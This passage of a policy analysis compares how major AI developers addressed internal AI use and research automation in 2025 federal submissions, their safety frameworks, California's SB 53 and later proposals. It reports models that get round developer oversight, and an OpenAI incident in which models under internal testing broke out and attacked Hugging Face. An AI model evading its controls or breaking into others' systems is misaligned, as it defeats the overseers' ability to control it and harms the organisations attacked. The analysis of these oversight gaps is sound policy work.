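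That comparison is limited because only the developers could see how they were using their models. An advocacy group that didn't raise the subject may not have known there was anything to report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google knew how much their engineers relied on AI in March 2025, whatever the amount was, so they had less excuse for not raising it.

### The two later federal requests

The government asked for views on AI policy twice more in 2025, giving developers further chances to raise the subject. On 29 April, NITRD (2025) invited comments by 29 May on a national strategy for AI research over the following three to five years. The notice focused on the federal government's own role in research, so a developer would have had to bring up companies' internal use of AI itself. It could have argued that officials cannot plan public research sensibly without knowing how fast companies are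 automating theirs.

NITRD also promised to consider the replies to the Action Plan request when it wrote the research strategy, so a developer satisfied with its March submission did not need to reply again. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the archive page for the research request, gives the aim as making the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

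The request that followed in September was even less likely to prompt such a proposal. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked which existing federal laws, rules and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* (2025), the request was part of carrying out the Action Plan, and comments were open until 27 October. Proposing a new reporting scheme would have run counter to the question, and companies that disliked the idea had no federal rule of this kind to complain about, because the quarterly reports had never begun.

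Neither notice includes developers' replies, so a developer may have raised internal use in its reply. By then, pressure for reports was coming from outside Washington. Within days of the September request, California enacted SB 53, which covers some internal use.

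## What the companies' own safety policies said about AI that does AI research

By March 2025 all six companies had published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. All of them except Meta set a threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared twelve companies' policies that month, lists automated research among the three most common threats, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR worried that AI capabilities, including dangerous ones, could grow or spread faster than people could put safeguards in place.

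The table covers the versions in force when the companies wrote to the White House.

| Company | Threshold for research automation | Duty to tell officials | In-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or roughly doubles the pace of progress | yes | covered |
| OpenAI | does open-ended machine-learning work (High), or research with no human help (Critical) | none | security rules at High, limits on development at Critical |
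| Google | roughly doubles the pace of progress, or automates all AI research at a competitive cost | an aim, under conditions | security rules, but no review of safeguards before use |
| Meta | none | none in its transparency provisions | considered when assessing other risks |
| Microsoft | automates all AI research at a fraction of human labour costs | none in the threshold | not addressed in the threshold |
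| Amazon | replaces human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks | none in the threshold | not addressed in the threshold |

### What the thresholds measured

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had the most exact threshold. A model would cross it by being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, and calculated the acceleration like this:

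1. The computing used to train frontier models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.
2. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold a year.
3. Improvements made after the main training run were worth about 3-fold, by an informal estimate.
4. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year.
5. Two years of such progress in a single year would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

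Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a similar first level, which a model reaches if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. At the second level, a model could fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools.

A company could automate much of its research without doubling the pace of progress. In the invented case, a model that wrote a third of the training code made the team only 11 to 25 per cent faster. To double the team's speed, the model would have to do half of the team's work. If coding took 60 per cent of the team's time, the model would have to write five-sixths of the code, and nobody could spend any time checking it. Even then, progress might not double, because it also depends on how many chips the company has.

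It is also hard to know what caused an acceleration. A developer that doubled its spending on chips might see faster progress without any help from its models. Anthropic partly addressed this by adding an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could rule out the full threshold for any model below the checkpoint. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test for the full threshold and specify the safeguards in more detail.

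OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed research automation under "model autonomy". A model would be at the Critical level if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI warned that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which an AI system keeps improving itself. At the High level, a model could do open-ended machine-learning tasks on the company's working code, such as using internal tools to train a new model. OpenAI had therefore publicly described research automation inside a developer 15 months before its Action Plan submission.

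In Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research and greatly accelerate it. The High level is broader and includes models that can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Amazon's threshold is narrower because it covers only automated research that produces models posing a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on weapons or cyberattacks.

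Meta (2025) set thresholds only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks. It started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could cause them, counting only outcomes whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Faster research is not in itself such an outcome. According to METR, Meta still considered automated research when it evaluated models, because it might make them more capable. This approach usefully ties every threshold to a specific harm, but if research speeds up, Meta would have less time to find out whether its next model could cause such harm.

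### Whom the companies would have told

Only Anthropic firmly promised to tell the government. It said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more than its ordinary protections. A model that crossed the research threshold would meet that condition, because it would need at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft by criminals and most other attackers. Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the company could not show that the model hadn't, so it might have notified officials before it was certain.

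Anthropic's promise did not specify an agency or a deadline, and the company could have kept it by saying only that a model needed stronger protection. Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting an outside trust.

Google DeepMind's commitment was much weaker. It would "aim to share information" with the authorities if a model had reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. A company that trusted its own safeguards would therefore have had nothing to report. The information shared might include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

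OpenAI's framework did not require the company to notify officials. Its safety team would send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leaders and the board. Independent auditors would check the test results, and the government would have access for model releases. People outside the company could therefore learn that a threshold had been crossed, but OpenAI did not promise to announce it.

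Meta planned to share information through model cards, research papers and the models themselves. The Microsoft and Amazon thresholds that METR quotes don't require the companies to tell anyone, but METR did find accountability measures in both companies' policies that could involve outsiders.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so its rule against deploying a model whose risk remained High after safeguards did not stop employees from using that model. OpenAI could also keep developing it. If the model could do open-ended machine-learning work, OpenAI might have immediately used it to help build its successor. OpenAI would have had to tighten security first, perhaps by limiting access to a list of named people, but those people would probably have been researchers. OpenAI defended its policy by arguing that there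 was not yet evidence that a model rated High could keep up a series of improvements, and that such a model would still be short of computing power.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's rules did apply inside the company. It would stop further development, except work that improved safety, until safeguards reduced the risk to High.

Google DeepMind would review its safeguards before releasing a model to the public without significant restrictions. Its misuse rules were about hostile actors with access to a released or stolen model, so a DeepMind engineer using an unreleased model to speed up research would not have counted as misuse. Its monitoring of models that might deceive people could have covered some internal work, since it applied to "high-stakes deployments". Google DeepMind acknowledged that society might need more than security and deployment rules to keep up with faster AI research,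 and said it was studying the question.

Anthropic's deployment rules treated its employees as users. For internal use, they required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive red-teaming needed for a public product. The company published summaries of its safety reports only when it deployed a model. If it kept a model for training or limited use, it said it would "likely" share the test details with a government body instead. In the invented case, officials would probably have learned that the model existed and how well it could program, but not that it was writing a third of the training code.

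Meta's risk assessments counted internal deployment as a kind of planned release, so its policy covered internal use of a model that could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that would significantly help an attacker, but it would let a core research team use it.

### The policies beside the submissions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had named research automation as a danger in their safety policies but left it out of their requests to the White House. Microsoft and Amazon probably did the same, judging by press accounts of their submissions. Meta had no threshold for research automation in its policy.

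Anthropic's omission is the most striking because its own policy offered a template for a federal request. The company had written that it hoped the policy would inform regulators about good practice, and it had promised to tell the government when one of its models crossed a research-automation threshold. It could have asked that every frontier developer do the same, but in its submission it asked only that officials encourage disclosure.

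Google DeepMind published its framework five weeks before Google's submission. The framework recommended security that could stop most operations by leading state hackers for any model that automated AI research, and stressed that the AI field "as a whole" had to adopt it. This makes sense because a thief who cannot steal one company's model can try another's. A federal rule is the most obvious way to make a whole field act, but Google did not ask for one. It did request federal guidelines on scaling policies, which could have covered research automation if the government had chosen to include it.

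OpenAI told the White House that the time needed to improve a model was shrinking and drew only optimistic conclusions, although its own framework had described the danger this trend could lead to.

These companies had clearly thought about the subject, though it may still have seemed remote to them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into its codebase before February 2025. That is a fair reason not to report current use in March 2025, but a weaker reason not to propose a duty that would start once a model reached a threshold, because such a duty would have required nothing of the companies until then.

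### How the policies changed

Anthropic replaced its policy on 31 March 2025, 25 days after publishing its submission. In the wording METR quotes, the new policy splits the old threshold in two, with automating an entry-level researcher at one level and dramatically accelerating progress at the next. By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on regular Risk Reports, on publishing and redacting them, and on outside review. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

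The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* closed part of the gap on internal use by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", but that promise would not require a report on a model it never released.

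The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, moved research automation out of the misuse category and gave it its own thresholds. Version 3.1, from April 2026, grouped it with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The old focus on thieves and hostile users was less suited to a company whose own models are doing its research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in a Substack newsletter, welcomes most of the changes but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

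Meta made the largest change on internal use. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the dangers it covers. Meta now promises to assess regularly whether its internal use of frontier models could lead to a catastrophe, and to send the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". This comes close to the reporting that none of the six companies is known to have proposed in 2025, though Meta decides when a summary is appropriate. Because the summary concerns the risks of internal use, Meta could also write a complete one without estimating how much of its research its models do.

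### The figures companies now publish

Two companies have begun to publish evidence of how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Three months before that post, it had reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its merged code. The two numbers can differ so much because a person can decide what to build and let the model write nearly all of the code.

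Anthropic's index is much closer than its old threshold to what an official would want to know, because it measures what the company does with its models. But Anthropic defined what "leads" means, chose the work to be rated and used its own models to rate it, as it acknowledged. Using models is reasonable when there is too much work for people to read. If the models make the same errors every month, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is still informative. If Anthropic changed the rating model during that period, or if the models overrate Claude's work, part of the rise could be a product of the rating method.

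How a company divides up its work also affects such an index. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, and a model leads the 26 shortest, which take up 5 per cent of the team's time. The model leads 26 per cent of the work if the company counts tasks, but 5 per cent if it counts time.

*Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements. The High level in its 2023 framework required open-ended tasks, so OpenAI could have its intern without having crossed that threshold. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

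Outsiders can test the models, but they can't check the companies' figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle how good the agents are, and the newer models behind the September announcements may do better. To check the 26 per cent figure, an outsider would need Anthropic's internal records of whether a person or an AI led each piece of work.

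## How the companies responded to laws that reach internal use

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first US law to cover a developer's internal use of its own models. None of the six companies is known to have proposed anything like it to the White House six months earlier. The bill contained a specific duty that they could support or oppose while it was pending.

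### What SB 53 requires

The act's heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All six companies easily pass the revenue test, so whether the act covers them depends on how much computing they use for training. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training a modest model and then using large amounts of computing to improve it.

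Three of the act's duties concern internal use:

1. The company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.
2. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", as well as before release.
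3. Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

A company is also legally bound to keep the commitments in its own framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The smallest company covered brings in that much revenue in about 18 hours.

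The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. The definition does not include research automation. If a model wrote a third of its successor's training code, Cal OES would hear about it only if the company had connected the code to one of these dangers and mentioned it in the summary.

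SB 53 therefore requires companies to report on the dangers of internal use, but the reports can omit which models staff run, what they use them for and how much research the models do. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company's published framework should prevent this by committing it to some assessments, but the company writes the framework itself.

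The public can read the framework, except for passages the company redacts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only Cal OES staff who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The act lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries, so they may never leave the office.

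### How the reports became confidential

The bill originally went further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version would have required developers to publish on their websites, on a schedule they set themselves, every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A Stanford Law School (2025) outline dated 26 August still lists publication of these assessments.

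Legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries in the amendments of 5 September. The committee's September analysis lists this among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Under the earlier version, outside researchers could have compared the companies' assessments and noticed what one company had left out. Now only a few state officials can make that comparison, and they see only summaries. A company may be more candid in a document its competitors will never read, but nobody outside the office can tell whether it has been.

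The committee said the duty was worth keeping even in this weaker form because the act's public transparency reports cover only released models, while the most serious risks may appear well before release. It also quoted the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, which observed that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

### What the companies said about the bill

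Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September (Anthropic, 2025). It was the first large AI company to do so, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic urged passage and listed confidential summaries of internal-use assessments among the bill's requirements. This is the only explicit support for the internal-use clause by any of the six companies while the bill was pending.

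Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments, so it was supporting the confidential version. It is unknown whether the company would have supported publication. Even so, the endorsement went well beyond its March submission, which asked only that officials encourage disclosure. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on them.

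Its main argument was that, without a law, competition could push developers with increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The argument is especially strong for internal use. Customers can compare two products' system cards, but they do not see what either company runs in-house, so a developer gains little business by voluntarily reporting its internal use.

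In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI instead proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it already worked with CAISI and had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code.

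Lehane did not name SB 53 or mention internal use. But the bill at that point still required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, and his proposal would have let a company meet California's requirements without publishing any. His best argument was that federal bodies can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise, which states lack. That is true of weapons tests but matters little for internal use, because the facts are in the company's own records and a state official can read a summary as well as a federal official can.

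The final act includes a much narrower version of OpenAI's idea. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer may then follow those standards instead. A developer that breaks the federal standards also violates the California act, so a signature alone is not enough. The option covers incident reporting, while the duty to send summaries about internal use is in a separate section.

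The committee's September lists of registered supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. The most direct objection to the internal-use clause came from three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, they said that reporting every three months was unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. CCIA's members include Google, Meta and Amazon, so the letter may reflect their views, but it is weak evidence of what any one of them thought.

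The groups' complaint about frequency is not very persuasive, because a company can propose a different schedule. Their security concern is more serious, since one state office would hold sensitive information from every large developer. To support it, they cited the expert group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, but that advice was about public disclosure, and by then the summaries were confidential. In the passages the committee printed, the groups asked for safeguards but did not ask legislators to delete the clause.

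None of the six companies is known to have objected to the internal-use clause in its own name.

### The first year of reports

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a compliance plan, on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, and describes how Anthropic would respond to an incident. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 29 May 2026, according to the website Aesop Academy (2026). It explains how OpenAI's safety practices correspond to SB 53 and the EU code, and also covers loss of control.

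In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. Because the model had been released, outsiders could compare its launch with OpenAI's published policy. A watchdog would find it much harder to make a similar case about internal use, because the evidence is inside the company or in a confidential file.

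Developers submit the internal-use summaries through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page doesn't list how many summaries have been received. A company reporting every three months from the start of 2026 would have sent three by the beginning of October, but the public has no way to check whether any company did.

Starting in 2027, the office must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. These could reveal a little about internal use, since the incident form includes a question about whether a company's internal use of a model was involved. The act does not require the office to publish anything about the quarterly summaries.

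### The attack that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested inside the company broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The attack exposed a gap in California's SB 53 because it did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily.

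The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without causing a reportable incident.

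It is also unclear whether the quarterly summaries would have covered the attack, because the act does not define internal use. A company could argue that a model being tested is still in development, and that internal use begins when staff start using it for their work. A stricter reading would count any use inside the company, and it fits the purpose of the clause better, since a model can evade control as easily during a test as when staff are using it.

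On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The request covers some activity before release, but not ordinary use by staff, such as having a model write training code.

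OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, and critics noticed the change. Nathan Calvin, who followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, called its claim of support "a little funny", though he welcomed its request for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could burden smaller competitors and protect the leaders, though he also thought the protections might be needed. His concern applies mainly if legislators later widen the law, because its main duties now fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

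### New York and Illinois

It is unclear whether New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain a duty like California's on internal use. The California committee compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. Both required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The committee did not mention any New York duty to report on internal use, but this is weak evidence about the final law because the committee was writing before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act.

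OpenAI later compiled a minimum list of federal requirements from what it saw as common ground among the California, New York and Illinois measures. The list includes security for unreleased model weights and evaluations for loss of control, but not periodic reports on internal use. California may be the only one of the three states that requires these reports, or OpenAI may have chosen to leave them out.

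OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois measures, which The Next Web describes as stronger than California's. OpenAI did not single out internal use in its published support, and the other five companies are not known to have commented on that subject in either state.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory federal rules

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. Eighteen months earlier he had proposed a voluntary partnership. The new request is based on OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal blueprint published on 2 June. The table compares the two positions.

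| | March 2025 | June and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would take part | companies that volunteer | the few developers of the most capable models, by law |
| Government testing | an option for participants | required before public release, with no power to block it |
| Internal use | not mentioned | outside assessors examine highly capable internal deployments |
| Research automation | not mentioned | developers give CAISI measurements of progress |
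| State laws on frontier safety | would no longer bind participants | would no longer bind any developer once federal rules are in place |

The 2026 proposals therefore cover internal use. Under the blueprint, developers above a certain level of capability would have to undergo periodic assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. The assessors would report to CAISI on highly capable models in internal use, how the company monitors them, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. The blueprint calls for this reporting because policymakers have limited information about that progress.

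This goes further than SB 53 because outsiders would do the assessments and look at research automation directly. But the blueprint does not specify the capability threshold, how often assessments would take place, or which measurements developers would share. A company could comply with a vague version by reporting very little, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's voluntary partnership.

In June OpenAI proposed requiring companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", which would not have covered the Hugging Face attack the following month. In September Lehane extended the proposal to incidents during development and evaluation. Under this proposal, if a model got past another organisation's security without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.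 Lehane also wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour.

The parts of Lehane's post that mention internal use most directly describe OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI was developing a system to monitor its frontier models, "including internal use", and to report serious cases of misalignment. Lehane hoped that this would inform federal reporting rules, but he did not ask Congress to require the same system. OpenAI had also introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before wider internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists alignment tests before deployment among the rules Lehane wanted in law, but his post describes the Astra test as a step OpenAI had already taken.

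The same article argues that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would add little to its burden. That criticism is fair for much of the list but less fair for internal use, because certified assessors would first have to be created and their visits would be new for every developer, including OpenAI.

OpenAI still wants federal law to override state law, but now wants states to legislate first. Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to keep passing similar frontier safety laws, which Congress could then adopt as a national standard. The blueprint calls on policymakers to preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, while leaving states their powers in other areas, such as protecting children. Lehane's support for state action was selective. He endorsed four more California bills in his post but,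 as The Next Web noted, did not mention a proposal that week from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state.

Under this plan, federal preemption would probably displace SB 53's internal-use summaries, since they concern the same risks. OpenAI could argue that assessments by qualified outsiders would be more informative than summaries written by the companies. But the blueprint also recommends giving CAISI new responsibilities gradually, as it gains staff and money. If Congress overrode state law on the day it passed the federal act, California's quarterly summaries could stop well before the first federal assessor visited a company.

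## What the differences show about the companies' incentives

Five explanations could account for why the March 2025 submissions differed and why none of them addressed internal use. A company may have asked for policies that suited its business model, or for rules that would burden its rivals. It may have written what it thought the Trump administration wanted to read, or what it sincerely believed about the risks. It may also have left out its internal work because keeping that work secret is worth money.

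| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Business model | a company asks for whatever helps its main product, whoever is in government |
| Burden on rivals | it favours duties that it already meets and that competitors would find expensive |
| Tailoring | its vocabulary and requests change with the reader |
| Belief about risk | it wants the same protections under friendly and unfriendly officials, even at some cost to itself |
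| Secrecy | it talks freely about products and foreign threats but avoids its own research methods |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same company, so a request helps to distinguish between them only when some predict it and others don't.

### Open weights and chips

Meta's defence of open-weight models fits the business model explanation very closely. Besides opposing export controls on such models, Meta urged federal agencies to use them wherever possible, PYMNTS reports. In September 2025 the government's purchasing agency announced an arrangement that made Meta's Llama models easier for every federal department to obtain (GSA 2025). Meta had already told the Biden administration in 2024 that it wanted American models to become the standard for developers worldwide, and under Trump it only added DeepSeek as a new reason.

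OpenAI sold closed models but did not ask for restrictions on open ones, even though a closed-model company that wanted to burden its rivals would be expected to. It called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, yet an August 2026 letter on its website, Microsoft (2026), argues that a strong open ecosystem matters more to American leadership than any single frontier model. A cloud company has a good commercial reason to think so, since it can charge customers for computing whichever model they run.

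The companies' requests on chips followed what they sold. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced American chips the middle tier could buy. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). Microsoft also wanted stronger enforcement of the requirement to keep the best chips in data centres that the government had certified as secure, saying that Chinese companies were renting such chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East. That may well have been true, but enforcement would also have sent some of those providers' legitimate customers to companies like Microsoft.

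Anthropic wanted tighter export controls than any of them. It sold neither chips nor cloud computing, so the controls would have cost it little and slowed DeepSeek, and three of the five explanations predict the request. Two details suggest that Anthropic sincerely believed in the controls. Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing, wanted better access to chips, so it probably disliked Anthropic's request. Anthropic also repeated its call for strict controls in July 2025, days after the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

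Anthropic (2025) also recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". If that included published weights, the recommendation was the opposite of Meta's request and would have hurt Meta badly. But the diffusion rule had exempted open-weight models, and Anthropic did not ask officials to end that exemption.

### Liability and government contracts

Google argued that developers should not answer for customers' misuse, as one would expect of a company that sells models to many businesses it cannot supervise closely. Among AI buyers, USTelecom, a trade group for telecommunications companies, took the opposite view and wanted "upfront obligations" on developers, according to Lima-Strong. Telecommunications companies mostly deploy AI that others build.

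The business model explanation fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic also sells models to businesses, but it did not ask for protection from liability. It did not raise copyright either, although authors had sued it in 2024 over its training data. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the government to protect training on publicly available material. Anthropic may have expected them to make the argument for everybody, or it may have preferred to use its ten pages for testing and chips.

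The clearest attempts to disadvantage rivals concerned government purchasing, not safety. Google wanted the government to rely less on "legacy vendors" and to combat "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". It named no company, but Microsoft sells much of the government's office software. OpenAI wanted agencies to buy from frontier AI labs, "not just their legacy IT providers". It also proposed faster security approval for AI tools, and suggested that to qualify, a vendor might need its own model among the top 20 in a recognised evaluation. OpenAI would have met that requirement, but it would have excluded small vendors that build products on other companies' models.

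### Anthropic's conditional duty to test

Anthropic already ran the national security tests that it thought the law might have to require, so a duty to run them would have cost it little and a newcomer more, as the burden explanation predicts. But its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, ran such tests too. A company that mainly wanted to impose costs on competitors would also have had no reason to make the duty depend on evidence that the government had not yet gathered.

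Sincere belief explains why Anthropic raised the subject, since it had argued publicly for regulation before Trump took office. But a company that thought only about the danger would surely have asked for more than a duty that might follow later. Anthropic appears to have chosen its subjects out of conviction and then reduced its requests to what these officials might accept.

### Counting the word "safety"

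Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI and Google both quoted other parts of that speech approvingly in their submissions. To gauge how well the companies had adapted to Vance's message, Platformer counted uses of the word "safety" and found one each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and none in Meta's.

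The count for OpenAI is too low. Its submission uses "safety" three times: in the name of the AI Safety Institute, in a line about representing American companies in "safety and security standards bodies", and in a request that foreign regulators adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". Anthropic also used the word three times, leaving aside web addresses, in the names of two government institutes and the title of the *International AI Safety Report*. Google used it once, when it asked the Commerce Department and NIST to develop "safety benchmarks", and this is the only use in the three texts that refers directly to technical work. The table also includes a count of the word "security", leaving out compounds such as "cybersecurity".

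| Company | "safety" | "security" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | about 40 |
| Anthropic | 3 | more than 40 |
| Google | 1 | more than 20 |
| Meta | 0, by Platformer's count | not counted |

The correction makes little difference to Platformer's point, because all three companies whose texts are available preferred the administration's word by a wide margin. Meta's 2024 letter to Biden's officials also supports that point. It said that Meta designed its open releases around "robustness and safety", among other things, and that its safeguards made systems safer. Part of the change may be due to the question, though, since in 2024 the government had asked specifically about the risks and benefits of open models.

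How often a submission uses a word like "safety" is a poor measure of its substance. Anthropic warned about biological weapons without calling the subject safety, and Google asked for guidelines on "responsible scaling", the term that Anthropic uses for its own safety policy. Anthropic also made requests that a company writing only to please the administration would have left out. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had founded, and encouraged the White House to use the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which Biden had signed, though it tactfully did not name him. Google went further toward pleasing the administration, writing that AI policy had "for too long" paid disproportionate attention to risks and that this was starting to change under the new administration.

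### What a submission costs

Sending a submission took a company little effort and carried little risk. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) let anybody reply by email, and companies faced no penalty for later contradicting what they had said. Officials had more than 10,000 replies to consider, so any single one was unlikely to have much influence. The companies also knew who would read their submissions and what those readers thought of regulation.

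Economists call such messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when a message has no direct consequences for its sender, the reader can learn less from it the further apart the two sides' interests are. If one company thinks AI is dangerous and another does not, but both want federal contracts, both could send the White House the same letter about American dominance, and officials could not tell from the letters which company thinks AI is dangerous.

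Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that an action is evidence of a quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality than for those who have it. Lobbying, election spending and signing legal codes are better evidence than an email because they require more of a company, although only some of them meet Spence's condition.

### Lobbying and elections

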